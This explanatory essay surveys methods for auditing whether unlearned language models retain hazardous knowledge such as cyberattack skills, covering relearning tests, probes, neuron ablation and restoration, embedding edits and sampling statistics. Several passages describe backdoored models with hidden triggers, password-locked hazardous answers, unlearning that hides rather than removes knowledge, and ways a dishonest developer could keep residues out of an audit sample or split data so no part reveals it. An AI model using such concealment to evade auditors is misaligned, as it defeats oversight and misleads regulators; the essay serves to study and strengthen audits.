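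Published studies have only partly met this standard. Deeb and Roger trained a model that had never encountered the invented birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. They took the best result over several settings, so part of that gap may be luck. If the original model scored close to 100% on the birthdays, the recovery rates below 35% were about what a model with no knowledge of them would achieve. McKinney and colleagues used the original model as their control, which shows how high the score could go but not how much a model could learn from scratch.

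The lack of a reference model is a serious problem when auditing for hazardous knowledge, but an audit can sometimes reach a conclusion without one. One training step on 64 examples is very unlikely to teach a model the answers to hundreds of varied biology questions, and training on Wikipedia text is even less likely to. If the model can answer them after such training, it probably already had the knowledge. In less obvious cases, smaller models trained on filtered data could serve as references.

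### When the test gives the wrong answer

If the facts in the two groups are not independent, recovery can wrongly suggest that the model retained knowledge. The original WMDP set contains near-duplicates, including two almost identical questions about software in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. If one is in T and the other in V, training on T teaches the model the answer to the question in V. Deeb and Roger removed such pairs, along with questions that tested a shared skill, which left only 785 of 3,260 cybersecurity and biology questions.

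Less obvious links are harder to remove. If a developer deletes a novel but keeps its reviews, for example, retraining on a few facts about the book might let the model work out other facts from what it learned in the reviews. A reference model trained on the same reviews could also do this.

Skills are the hardest to test this way, because practising one part of a skill usually helps with the rest. Deeb and Roger accept that their method doesn't cover abilities such as coding, for which they see no easy way to construct independent groups. Finding and exploiting server flaws is such an ability. The regulator in the example could still order a relearning test, but the result would depend almost entirely on the comparison with a reference model.

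If the auditor recovers nothing, the result is even harder to interpret, because they may not have tried hard enough. RepNoise adds noise to a model's internal handling of harmful text to make retraining difficult. After an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, Deeb and Roger still recovered as much accuracy from a RepNoise model as from the original. Training for too long can also hide recovery. In one experiment by Hu and colleagues, success fell after about 40 steps, so an auditor who tested the model only at the end of a long run could have missed the peak.

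Unlearning may also have blocked each fact in a different part of the network, in which case undoing the block on T need not affect V. A dishonest developer could try to build a model that resists training and gives its hazardous answers only after a secret password. The relearning test would then find nothing, although anyone with the password could still get the answers.

An auditor can check how sensitive the test is by running it on a model with deliberately hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger built one by teaching the birthdays to the first half of a model's layers and then unlearning them using only the second half. The first half didn't change during unlearning, so the information must still have been there. Unlearning reduced accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. If a test can't recover knowledge that the auditor knows is present, then failing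 to recover knowledge from the developer's model is little evidence that the knowledge is absent.

Even a sensitive test covers only the training that the auditor tried. The auditor should therefore report the training text, the number of steps and the learning rates with the result. If the developer publishes the weights, an attacker can keep trying other combinations long after the audit ends.

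## Reading the inside of a model for traces of the category

A relearning test can show that knowledge was still in the weights, but not where it was or what kept the model from using it. An auditor with white-box access can also study how the model processes text about the category without changing the weights. The four main methods are training probes on the activations, comparing the model with an earlier copy of itself, looking for parameters tied to a concept, and switching single neurons off or back to an earlier state.

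### Probes

To build a probe, the auditor runs the model on a few thousand texts, half of them about attacking servers, and records the activations x at one layer. The simplest kind of probe then estimates

P(attack text) = σ(w · x + b)

where w and b are the probe's own parameters, which the auditor fits to the labelled texts, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The auditor then tries the probe on new texts. If both kinds of text are equally common, a probe with error rate e shows that the activations carry at least

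1 − h(e) bits, where h(e) = −e · log₂ e − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)

of information about the label, out of a possible one bit. A probe that is right 90% of the time therefore demonstrates at least 0.53 bits. A probe that fails sets no upper limit, because the information may be present in a form that the probe can't read. If the label depends on whether two activations have the same sign, for example, a linear probe like this one can't learn the rule, but a slightly larger classifier can.

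False positives are a bigger problem. The probe described here would succeed on almost any language model, because attack write-ups are full of words like "port" and "payload", and a model can process those differently from a recipe without having any hazardous knowledge. The probe has learned to recognise the category, so an auditor can't infer from its success what knowledge the model contains. Similarly, a model trained without any text about consciousness could probably still distinguish an essay on pain from a recipe by the essay's medical vocabulary.

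It's better to look for something that only a model with the knowledge would have, such as a difference between its activations on right and wrong answers. But to train a probe to detect this difference, the auditor has to label which answers are right, and the probe may learn the answers from those labels. With 4,096 activations per text and only 1,000 texts, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones. The facts used to test the probe therefore have to be independent of the facts used to train it, as in a relearning test.

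The auditor also needs a reference model for comparison. If the probe picks the right answer out of two 70% of the time in the unlearned model and 52% of the time in the reference model, the unlearned model has probably kept some trace of the category. If the probe recognises attack text 96% of the time in one model and 95% in the other, it has found an ability that both models share.

Unlearning can create the signal that a probe detects. Some methods drastically change how a model processes any text in the category, so a probe may recognise that text more easily after unlearning than before. This result would be evidence against the influence claim, since a retrained model wouldn't process the text that way, but it wouldn't show that the knowledge remained.

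A model also may not rely on the information a probe uses. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors (behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger) in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They pushed the activations along a probe's direction, built from six questions in an earlier Anthropic post on detecting backdoored models. This worked no better than pushing along random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have the trigger.

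### Comparing the model with an earlier copy

A developer that has unlearned a model usually still has the original, and the auditor can give both models the same text and compare their activations. Goel and colleagues turned this into a measurement. They trained one probe on each model to predict whether a text belonged to the forget set, and required the two probes to agree. In their notation, Y is the correct label, B is the original model's activations and U is the unlearned model's. The information then divides as follows:

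I(Y; B) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

I(Y; U) = information only in U + residual knowledge

Residual knowledge is what the activations of both the original and the unlearned model reveal about whether a question came from the forget set. For a question about a book by the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the original model's probe gave a 95% probability that it came from the forget set, and the unlearned model's probe gave 17%. For a question about another author, Xin Lee Williams, the probabilities were 92% and 85%, so unlearning had hardly changed how recognisable that question was.

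The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the invented authors in TOFU.

| Method | Forget Quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained without the data | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

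If both labels are equally common and the probe makes both kinds of error equally often, 0.41 bits means the probe is right about 86% of the time, 0.08 bits about 67%, and 0.002 bits about 53%. The last row is the control that most studies of this kind lack. A probe that succeeded only by recognising the authors' names should have succeeded on the retrained model too.

The other rows seem inconsistent. By definition, unlearned and residual knowledge add up to the information in the original model, so their sum should be the same for every method. But the two columns add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU. Unless the methods started from different models, some of these estimates must be off by more than RMU's whole residual score. The ranking may still be right, since RMU had the lowest residual score and gradient ascent the highest in all three model families the team tested.

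Goel and colleagues suggest that residual knowledge near zero could serve as a certificate of unlearning. This is doubtful because their method gives only a lower limit on the residual information. A high score can show that a model failed, but information may remain even when the score is low, since the method relies on two simple probes on the final hidden layer. They acknowledge that they can't offer certified guarantees and that the audit covers activations, not weights.

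The scores are some evidence of how secure a model is. Across models and methods, residual knowledge had correlations of 0.45 to 0.71 with the success of two attacks, one that trained the model further and one that removed a direction from its activations. For a membership inference test, the correlations were 0.24 to 0.51. But the probes test for membership of the forget set, so a regulator couldn't use even an accurate score to determine whether a model retains hazardous knowledge in general.

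Comparison can also reveal what a developer has added to a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied models that had received extra training on one narrow subject. They compared each model's activations on the first few words of unrelated text with those of the version before that training. The average difference was enough to indicate the subject. When they added this difference to the model's activations as it generated text, the output resembled the extra training material.

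An auditor could use this to check whether a developer has recently trained a model on attack write-ups. Unlearning is also narrow training, so it may leave similar traces. But Minder and colleagues found that the traces largely disappeared when the extra training also included ordinary text, and they warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models trained on broader material. An auditor who finds no trace therefore can't conclude that the category was absent, especially if the model saw it during its original training, when attack write-ups were a small part of an enormous mixture. In that case, the only earlier copy to compare with is the set of random numbers from which training began.

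*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic Fellows Program post dated 23 November, is the most direct test of comparison as an auditing tool. It compares models, neuron by neuron, with their versions before extra training. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the test included 58 models with hidden behaviours and ten clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each one without knowing what training the model had received. It identified the hidden behaviour 40% of the time when it had access only to outputs, 61% when it could also push the model along the directions that training had changed most, and 75% when it could read the neurons as well.

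One model's hidden behaviour was to talk about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings found it in all three attempts. A 25% miss rate is still high for an audit meant to prove absence. If the odds of a hidden behaviour are even before the audit, there are no false alarms, and every miss is reported as a clean result, then a model that passes still has a 20% chance of having a hidden behaviour. The same Claude model also judged the answers by comparing them with the training descriptions, which a real auditor would not have.

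### Parameters tied to a concept

Probes and activation comparisons depend on the texts that the auditor chooses. Some traces are visible in the parameters without any input. One place to look is v, the fixed pattern that a neuron adds. To interpret it, the auditor can multiply it by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next word:

s = E · v

This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If "Hogwarts", "wizard" and "Dumbledore" get the highest scores, the neuron pushes the model towards words about Harry Potter whenever its activation is positive.

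*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConceptVectors, a benchmark built on this idea that lists hundreds of concepts and the parameter vectors that encode them in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly made the models use them less. Damaging the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models harder to manipulate with adversarial prompts.

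The test is attractive because it examines the weights directly, so its result doesn't depend on how the model answers. But an intact vector is only part of what a model needs to recall a fact, since other parameters determine when the neuron activates. A changed vector doesn't prove removal, because the same knowledge may also be in vectors that nobody has labelled. The benchmark covers only concepts for which researchers could find a clear vector, and "how to find an unpatched flaw" may not be one of them. A reference model would also have vectors for "server" and "password", which it needs for ordinary computing questions.

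Even a vector that clearly helps with hacking questions may have other uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" both on questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An auditor who looked only at the cybersecurity prompts might mark this neuron as hazardous, and a developer who deleted it could damage the model's knowledge of the Bible.

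They argue that it is easier to understand such a neuron by what it adds than by what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. How many neurons have one clear role is still in dispute, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports.

### Switching neurons off and back

The auditor can test whether the model uses a neuron by setting the neuron's activation to zero and asking the question again. If the right answer becomes much less likely, the neuron contributed to it. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the auditor has changed the computation and observed the effect.

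Switching off a single neuron is rarely conclusive, though. 新智元 reports that for 15 of 18 facts in the companion study, the researchers had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to delete the fact. If an auditor switches off one neuron and the model still gives the answer, other neurons may have supplied it. If the auditor switches off hundreds, the model may get the answer wrong because of general damage. The usual control is to switch off the same number of randomly chosen neurons and see whether that does as much harm.

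A wrong answer can also look plausible. When the researchers disabled neurons that helped a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. Someone who knew neither man's work would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

In an unlearned model, the auditor can restore selected neurons to their state before unlearning. If restoring a few of them brings back many answers, unlearning probably left most of the knowledge in place.

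### How 23 models hid their knowledge of cyberattacks

Shone and Dunlap applied this method and others to 23 public models that had undergone unlearning, using the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), the models' accuracy on the usual multiple-choice exam fell towards chance while their general performance held up.

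The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the possible answers. By this measure, as mentioned earlier, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions that the original model had got right. The other nine may have lost the knowledge, or unlearning may have hidden it from this measure too.

They found two ways in which unlearning lowered the scores. The methods with the best exam results acted like a backdoor. After unlearning, certain neurons activated 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text but stayed weak on other text. The large activations added noise that disrupted how the model computed its answer without removing the knowledge behind it.

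The training objective of RMU shows how this can happen. Let h(x) be the model's activations at a chosen layer and h₀(x) the original model's. RMU minimises

‖h(x_forget) − c · u‖² + α · ‖h(x_keep) − h₀(x_keep)‖²

where u is a random direction, c is a number that sets its size, and α balances the two goals. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless pattern, and the second keeps everything else the same. Neither term requires the model to lose a single fact. It is enough to recognise the subject and fill the running list with junk.

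Arditi and Chughtai made this argument in an informal research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024). They recovered much of the lost performance by removing one direction from the activations. RMU had the lowest residual score in the audit by Goel and colleagues, but their probes read only the final hidden layer, after any disruption has passed through most of the network. The knowledge could still be intact in the weights despite a low score there.

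Shone and Dunlap ran a similar experiment on K-FADE and on CUT, a method that Li and colleagues announced with a 4,157-question version of WMDP. On cybersecurity questions, unlearning had shifted these models' activations in one overall direction. If d is that direction, with length 1, the standard way to remove it is

x′ = x − (x · d) d

Removing the direction raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%, according to 新智元. If this share covers the same questions as the main count, these models were among the nine that didn't rank the correct answer first on most of them, and the figure of 14 would understate how many models had kept the knowledge.

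The researchers removed the same direction for every question, so this change, like the irrelevant Hindi text, is very unlikely to have given the model the right answers.

With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, by contrast, the model appeared to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it shortly before the output. These methods had strengthened neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, by 3 to 50 times in most cases and by hundreds of times for TAR. The damage therefore extended well beyond cybersecurity. This fits the earlier finding by Che and colleagues that their TAR model could barely write fluent text.

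In several models, the researchers restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, which shows that the result depended on which neurons they restored.

The random control doesn't rule out the possibility that the restored neurons bring back the missing knowledge themselves, since they come from the original model. Each neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 12,000 parameters, so a few dozen could easily hold the answers to 1,987 four-option questions, which take only about 4,000 bits. But the models don't seem to store facts this way. If deleting one fact usually takes at least 44 neurons, a few dozen are unlikely to contain a large part of what a model knows about cybersecurity. An auditor could check by transplanting the same neurons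 into a reference model that started from the same weights but never trained on the category. If that model could then answer the questions, the knowledge was in the transplanted neurons.

Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The WMDP benchmark may encourage hiding, because developers train a model to forget one collection of texts (the forget set) and then test it on questions that may concern other facts. A method that erased only the forget set might do badly on the test, according to Infobae's account of the researchers' reasoning. To do well, it has to affect the whole subject, and the easiest way is to recognise the subject and interfere. The researchers doubt that a trained model can fully forget cybersecurity facts that weren't in the forget set.

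The study doesn't show that removal is impossible. As Inc. Russia notes, the results concern particular models and methods. The models were public ones, not Anthropic's commercial systems, and the 23 models aren't independent tests if several share a method or an original model. The study also didn't measure whether any of them could help someone carry out an attack, and breaking into a server is much harder than ranking the right answer above three wrong ones.

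### Option letters or answer text

These results seem to conflict with those of Jang and colleagues, who found in 2025 that unlearned models' answer probabilities mostly agreed with the answers the models gave. The most likely explanation is that the two teams scored different things.

Jang and colleagues showed the model a question with four options and compared the probabilities of the option letters. To give the right letter, a model has to work out the answer, match it to an option and produce that option's letter. If unlearning disrupts any of these steps, both the letter and the probabilities will be wrong. Agreement between them shows that the model gives the letter to which it assigns the highest probability, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the answer.

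Shone and Dunlap removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the words in each answer. A model can do well on this test even if it can no longer handle the multiple-choice format. The studies also differed in other ways. Jang and colleagues used biology questions and versions of one model, Zephyr-7B, and the two studies only partly overlapped in their unlearning methods. Scoring the same models both ways would show how much of the disagreement comes from the letters.

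Scoring the text can also give false positives, because the correct answer is sometimes just the most natural-sounding one. Suppose any fluent model ranks the correct answer first on 300 of 1,000 questions for this reason, and the original model also knows the answers to 200 others, for a total of 500 correct. A reference model that knows nothing about cyberattacks would still get 300 of those 500 right, or 60%. By the standard used in the main count, it would look like a model that had kept its knowledge.

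Chance is therefore not 25% on questions selected because the original model got them right. Neither Infobae nor 新智元 reports a reference model's score on these questions. That score could reverse the conclusion for a model that ranks the correct answer first on just over half of them. It would matter less for the models that reached 72% to 84% after the researchers removed one direction, unless natural wording gives away far more of the answers than in this example.

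## Does an audit have to cover the whole network?

In several of the 23 unlearned models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought back answers that the exam had failed to find. An auditor who happened to skip those neurons would have missed them. A regulator might reasonably conclude that the auditor has to examine everything, by an argument like this:

1. To certify that a category is absent is to make a claim about everything the model holds.
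2. Outputs show only some of the ways in which the model can use what it holds.
3. Knowledge can sit in any part of the network.
4. A part that nobody has examined may therefore hold whatever remains of the category.
5. So only an audit of the whole network can certify absence.

The whole network here means every parameter of the model under audit.

### What the auditor is certifying

The knowledge claim is that nobody can recover the information from the model. It is false if even one method for breaking into servers survives anywhere in the weights.

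The other three claims require different evidence. An auditor needs training records to check provenance, the developer's procedure to check influence, and sampled outputs, assessed with the 3/n rule, to check behaviour. A regulator should therefore check which claim the developer has made before demanding full coverage.

Auditors can try only a few of the possible prompts, which supports the premise about outputs, but there is a good objection to it. An auditor who inspects half the neurons learns nothing about the other half, but asking the model a question runs it from its first layer to its last. On this view, every output test covers the whole network, and so does a relearning test, which can change every parameter.

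An auditor can test a network as a whole without examining each part, but running a neuron doesn't reveal everything it could do. If its activation stays at zero, the neuron adds nothing to the answer, so the auditor learns nothing about the pattern it would have added on another input. In some models, most neurons don't even run for a given token. A mixture-of-experts model divides the neurons in a layer into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of the groups for each token.

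### Where knowledge sits

An auditor looking for cybersecurity knowledge probably can't inspect just one part of the network, because models don't seem to store each subject in a separate place. Shone and Dunlap tested how models recall facts by switching neurons off, and they usually had to change many neurons before a model gave a wrong answer. Most of those neurons represented ideas related to the fact, so the researchers conclude that facts are spread out but still readable. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. An auditor might therefore be able to interpret neurons the same way throughout the network.

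The best reason to doubt that an auditor has to examine the whole network is that, if the relevant neurons have recognisable meanings, the auditor can search for them. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor who starts with neurons that respond to text about exploits and passwords will probably find a residue much sooner than one who picks neurons at random.

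However, a search like this covers only the places where the auditor expects to find something, and developers have already overlooked one possible place, the embedding layer. This is a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and a language model starts by looking up each token in it. Leading unlearning methods edit the neurons but not this table. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) proposed that the rows for tokens such as "Hogwarts" contain some knowledge of Harry Potter, and that this makes it easier for a model to relearn the rest.

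Their method, EMBER, approximates each row as a sum of components, each of which appears in the rows of only a few tokens. A component that appears mainly in the rows for "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand" presumably concerns the books. After a language model has checked the match, EMBER subtracts such components from those rows:

e_new = e − δ · (y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + …)

Here e is the token's row, z₁, z₂ and so on are the components that concern the books, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the amounts of each in that row. With δ = 1, EMBER subtracts exactly these amounts. Suslik and colleagues found that it often worked better to subtract more.

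The researchers tested 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis, on a Gemma model and a Llama model. After unlearning, they retrained each model on a few paragraphs about the concept and asked it multiple-choice questions with four options. The Llama model's accuracy after retraining was 70% to 76% with earlier methods, and 35% when the researchers edited both the neurons and the embedding table. For each concept, the edits to the table affected at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

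This is good evidence that the embedding table affects how easily a model relearns, but weaker evidence that the table stores the facts. Replacing the same rows with an average row should remove most of what distinguished those tokens, yet the Llama model still answered 69.6% of the questions correctly before any retraining. EMBER on its own lowered the score to 45.8%, although it subtracted only part of each row. Removing part of a row can't take away more information than replacing the whole row, so some of EMBER's effect may come from altered rows disrupting the rest of the network. The 35% score is above the 25% expected from guessing, but a model might learn that much from the paragraphs alone, so a reference model's score after the same retraining would also help.

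An audit of neurons leaves out more than the embedding table. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 460,000 neurons with about 12,000 parameters each, so its neurons contain roughly 5.5 billion parameters. Most of the other 2.5 billion are in the embedding table, the matrix used to choose the next word, and the attention components, which move information from one word to another. An auditor who inspected every neuron would still miss about 30% of the model's parameters.

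### How many neurons an auditor has to inspect

An auditor may not have to examine the whole network, even if knowledge can sit anywhere in it. If the auditor picks neurons at random, the sample should include part of any reasonably large residue of that knowledge.

A planted behaviour can rest on about ten neurons, and comparing the model with a trusted copy can reveal it. Suppose that the auditor has no such copy, that ten neurons hold what remains of the category, and that the auditor recognises each of these decisive neurons on sight. If the auditor inspects a random share c of all the neurons, then

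P(at least one of the ten) = 1 − (1 − c)^10

P(all ten) = c^10

For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, c has to be 26%. For a 95% chance of meeting all ten, it has to be 99.5%. In a model with 460,000 neurons, the auditor would have to inspect about 119,000 to meet one, but could leave only about 2,400 uninspected if they needed all ten. The same formulas work for other numbers of decisive neurons:

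| Decisive neurons | Coverage for a 95% chance of at least one | Coverage for a 95% chance of all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 99.95% |

A larger residue is easier to detect but harder to find in full. The auditor may need only one decisive neuron to refute the developer's claim, but needs all of them to list what the developer still has to remove, because any that the auditor misses will stay in the model.

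A clean result from a partial inspection also has some value. If the auditor inspects 26% of the neurons and finds nothing, a residue of ten or more scattered neurons is unlikely, because the inspection would miss one that large at most 5% of the time. But it would miss a single decisive neuron 74% of the time, so it can't support a certificate of absence, which has to rule out a residue of any size.

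An auditor who inspects 10,000 of 460,000 neurons and finds nothing still can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that about 136 decisive neurons remain. That is enough to matter, because restoring just a few dozen brought suppressed answers back.

These figures assume that the decisive neurons' positions are independent of one another. If all ten are in the same layer of a 32-layer model and the auditor inspects eight complete layers chosen at random, the chance of inspecting any of them is 25%. Picking the same number of neurons individually at random would raise it to about 94%. A dishonest developer who knew the sample in advance could also keep the residue out of it, so the auditor should draw the sample only after the developer hands over the weights.

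Perfect recognition is an even more generous assumption. If the auditor inspects the entire network but recognises each decisive neuron only 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of finding all ten is 0.9^10, or 35%. Even with full coverage, a 95% chance of finding all ten requires a recognition rate of about 99.5% per neuron. Imperfect recognition matters much less if the auditor needs to find only one. At a 90% recognition rate, the coverage needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one rises from 26% to 29%.

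If the auditor wrongly flags one ordinary neuron in a thousand, inspecting the whole model produces about 460 false alarms along with the nine or ten real finds. The auditor then has to test each flagged neuron, for instance by switching it off, before using it as evidence against the developer.

An auditor trying to detect a residue can therefore inspect a sample, starting with the most likely places and stopping at the first confirmed find. To certify from the weights alone that no residue exists, the auditor must inspect every part of the network, so the whole-network argument is right about that case. Even complete coverage is not enough if the auditor fails to recognise some of what they inspect.

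An audit does not always have to cover the whole network if other evidence is available. Reliable training records may show that the category never entered the model. If the auditor has an earlier copy of the model known to be free of the category, they can concentrate on what has changed since then and how those changes interact with the rest of the network.

### A network small enough to read completely

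Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, examined unlearning in networks so simple that researchers can read what they have learned directly from the weights. The input is a list of true-or-false values, such as x₀ to x₁₅. The network has to decide whether they satisfy a formula like

(x₆ ∧ x₁₅ ∧ x₁₁ ∧ x₁₀) ∨ (x₉ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₀ ∧ x₇) ∨ …

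where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true when every variable in at least one clause is true.

These networks have only two layers. In the first, some neurons have clearly positive weights on the variables of a particular clause and push the network towards answering "true". Others suppress false alarms, which can occur when a few variables from different clauses are true together. A grid of the weights, with a row for each neuron and a column for each variable, shows which clauses the network has learned.

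Kodama and colleagues treated each clause as a piece of knowledge and made networks unlearn chosen clauses using gradient ascent, task vectors or distillation. The task-vector method trains the network further on the clause, records how the weights change, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original on data that leaves the clause out. The team tuned each method so that the network stopped detecting the chosen clause but still recognised the others.

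They then retrained the networks only on the other clauses and counted a clause as recovered if the network detected at least 80% of the inputs that satisfied it. The table gives the results for formulas whose clauses share no variables. The distance compares the clause's weights before and after unlearning. It is 0 if the weights keep the same proportions and 1 if they point in unrelated directions.

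| Method | Distance, neurons that detect clauses | Distance, neurons that suppress false alarms | Recovered within 60 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.002 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 0.017 | 83% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0.989 | 0% |

After gradient ascent or the task-vector method, the network's answers suggested that the clause was gone, but its pattern was still in the weights. Many of these networks detected the clause again after training only on other clauses.

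Distillation was the exception. The retraining results are more convincing evidence of this than the distance of about 1, which doesn't prove much by itself because a student's neurons may not be in the same order as the original's. Training on other clauses never brought the missing clause back, and training on the clause itself took a median of 17 epochs to restore detection, compared with 7 after gradient ascent and 10 after the task-vector method. The student is close to the reference model that audits of large models usually lack.

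To see how the clause came back, the team also compared the change retraining made to each neuron's weights for a clause with the change unlearning had made. In networks unlearned with the task-vector method, an average of 91% to 100% of the size of the retraining change lay along the line of the earlier change. For a clause with four variables, a change in a random direction would average about 42%. Retraining seems to have restored the old weights rather than found a new way to detect the clause.

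With 16 true-or-false inputs, there are only 65,536 possible lists, so an auditor could test every one. But even if the model passed every test, that would establish only the behaviour claim, because a little retraining might still bring the clause back.

The researchers could do this audit because they already knew how such a network represents a clause. Nobody has a comparable account of how a language model represents a method for breaking into a server. Kodama and colleagues leave to future work whether their results apply to larger models.

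### How much of a large model anyone can read

Researchers long thought most neurons in language models were unreadable, because a single neuron can respond to several apparently unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published by the AI company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that much of this confusion came from poor tools and a misreading of early examples. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes.

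A neuron adds its fixed pattern when its activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative. The two can serve different purposes, so each sign is treated as a separate "neuron pole". In Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, his team's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

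A model with 460,000 neurons would have 920,000 poles, and if the same shares held, between 18,000 and 37,000 of them would be unexplained. Ten decisive poles scattered at random would have an 18% to 34% chance of including at least one that the auditor couldn't interpret. Explaining the rest would be remarkable progress for a researcher trying to understand the model, but a residue of a few dozen neurons could easily fit within the unexplained part.

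The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Counting the weaker activations gives the neuron more jobs. One of his tools also wrongly assigned it unrelated jobs because the tool used only earlier text, which left out the next word, "boat". In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

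Neel Nanda, who leads research on interpreting models at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of its examples still look to him like neurons with unrelated meanings, and that he doesn't think the work significantly changes the big picture. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use, including whether a neuron activates on a coherent set of inputs and whether it plays a single causal role. The choice of definition matters a great deal because a neuron can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, the neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel contributes consistently on two unrelated subjects.

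As thezvi notes, the 90% figure for readable neurons isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% from Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from that project. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. This is still a large improvement, although the standard for a readable neuron may also have changed.

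In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in a different model, the mixture-of-experts Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, another model could predict whether the neuron would activate strongly in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random text. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activations with ones predicted from the descriptions. The replacements repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers considered repairable.

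These results are impressive, but an auditor needs finer distinctions. Telling attack write-ups from a server maintenance manual is harder than telling them from random text. The missing 27% could also matter if it included the neuron's contribution to the category under audit. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

They also found that the model's average loss depends mostly on strong activations. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts to zero for each token, the average loss rose by only 2.9%. An auditor still can't safely ignore weak activations, because an average can hide a complete failure on a rare subject. Suppose the model's average loss is 2, and switching off weak activations raises the loss by 10 on one token in 10,000. The average then rises by 0.001, or 0.05%. The model's performance on a category could therefore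 depend entirely on weak activations, even if switching them off made no visible difference to the average loss.

Larger models also give the auditor more to examine. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons. The amount an auditor has to inspect depends on that number, not the share. The post is too recent to have attracted much scrutiny.

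### What neurons do together

An auditor who described every neuron correctly could still miss the category, because it could depend on how neurons work together. In an example from Nanda, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it activates along with a neuron for socks. A more ordinary model might find server flaws by combining a neuron that recognises login pages with one that recognises memory errors, even though accurate descriptions of both neurons would be harmless.

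In an extreme case, data can be split between two parts of a network so that neither part alone contains any information about it. Suppose a developer wants to hide a phone number whose first digit is 7. The developer stores a random digit, say 9, in one part of the network and 8 in another. These add up to 17, and dropping the ten gives 7. The developer does the same for the other nine digits, with a new random digit each time. Each part by itself is a list of random digits, so an auditor who read both parts perfectly, but separately, would find nothing. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an exact arrangement, but a developer could build one deliberately. There are mathematical limits on detecting some kinds of deliberate concealment.

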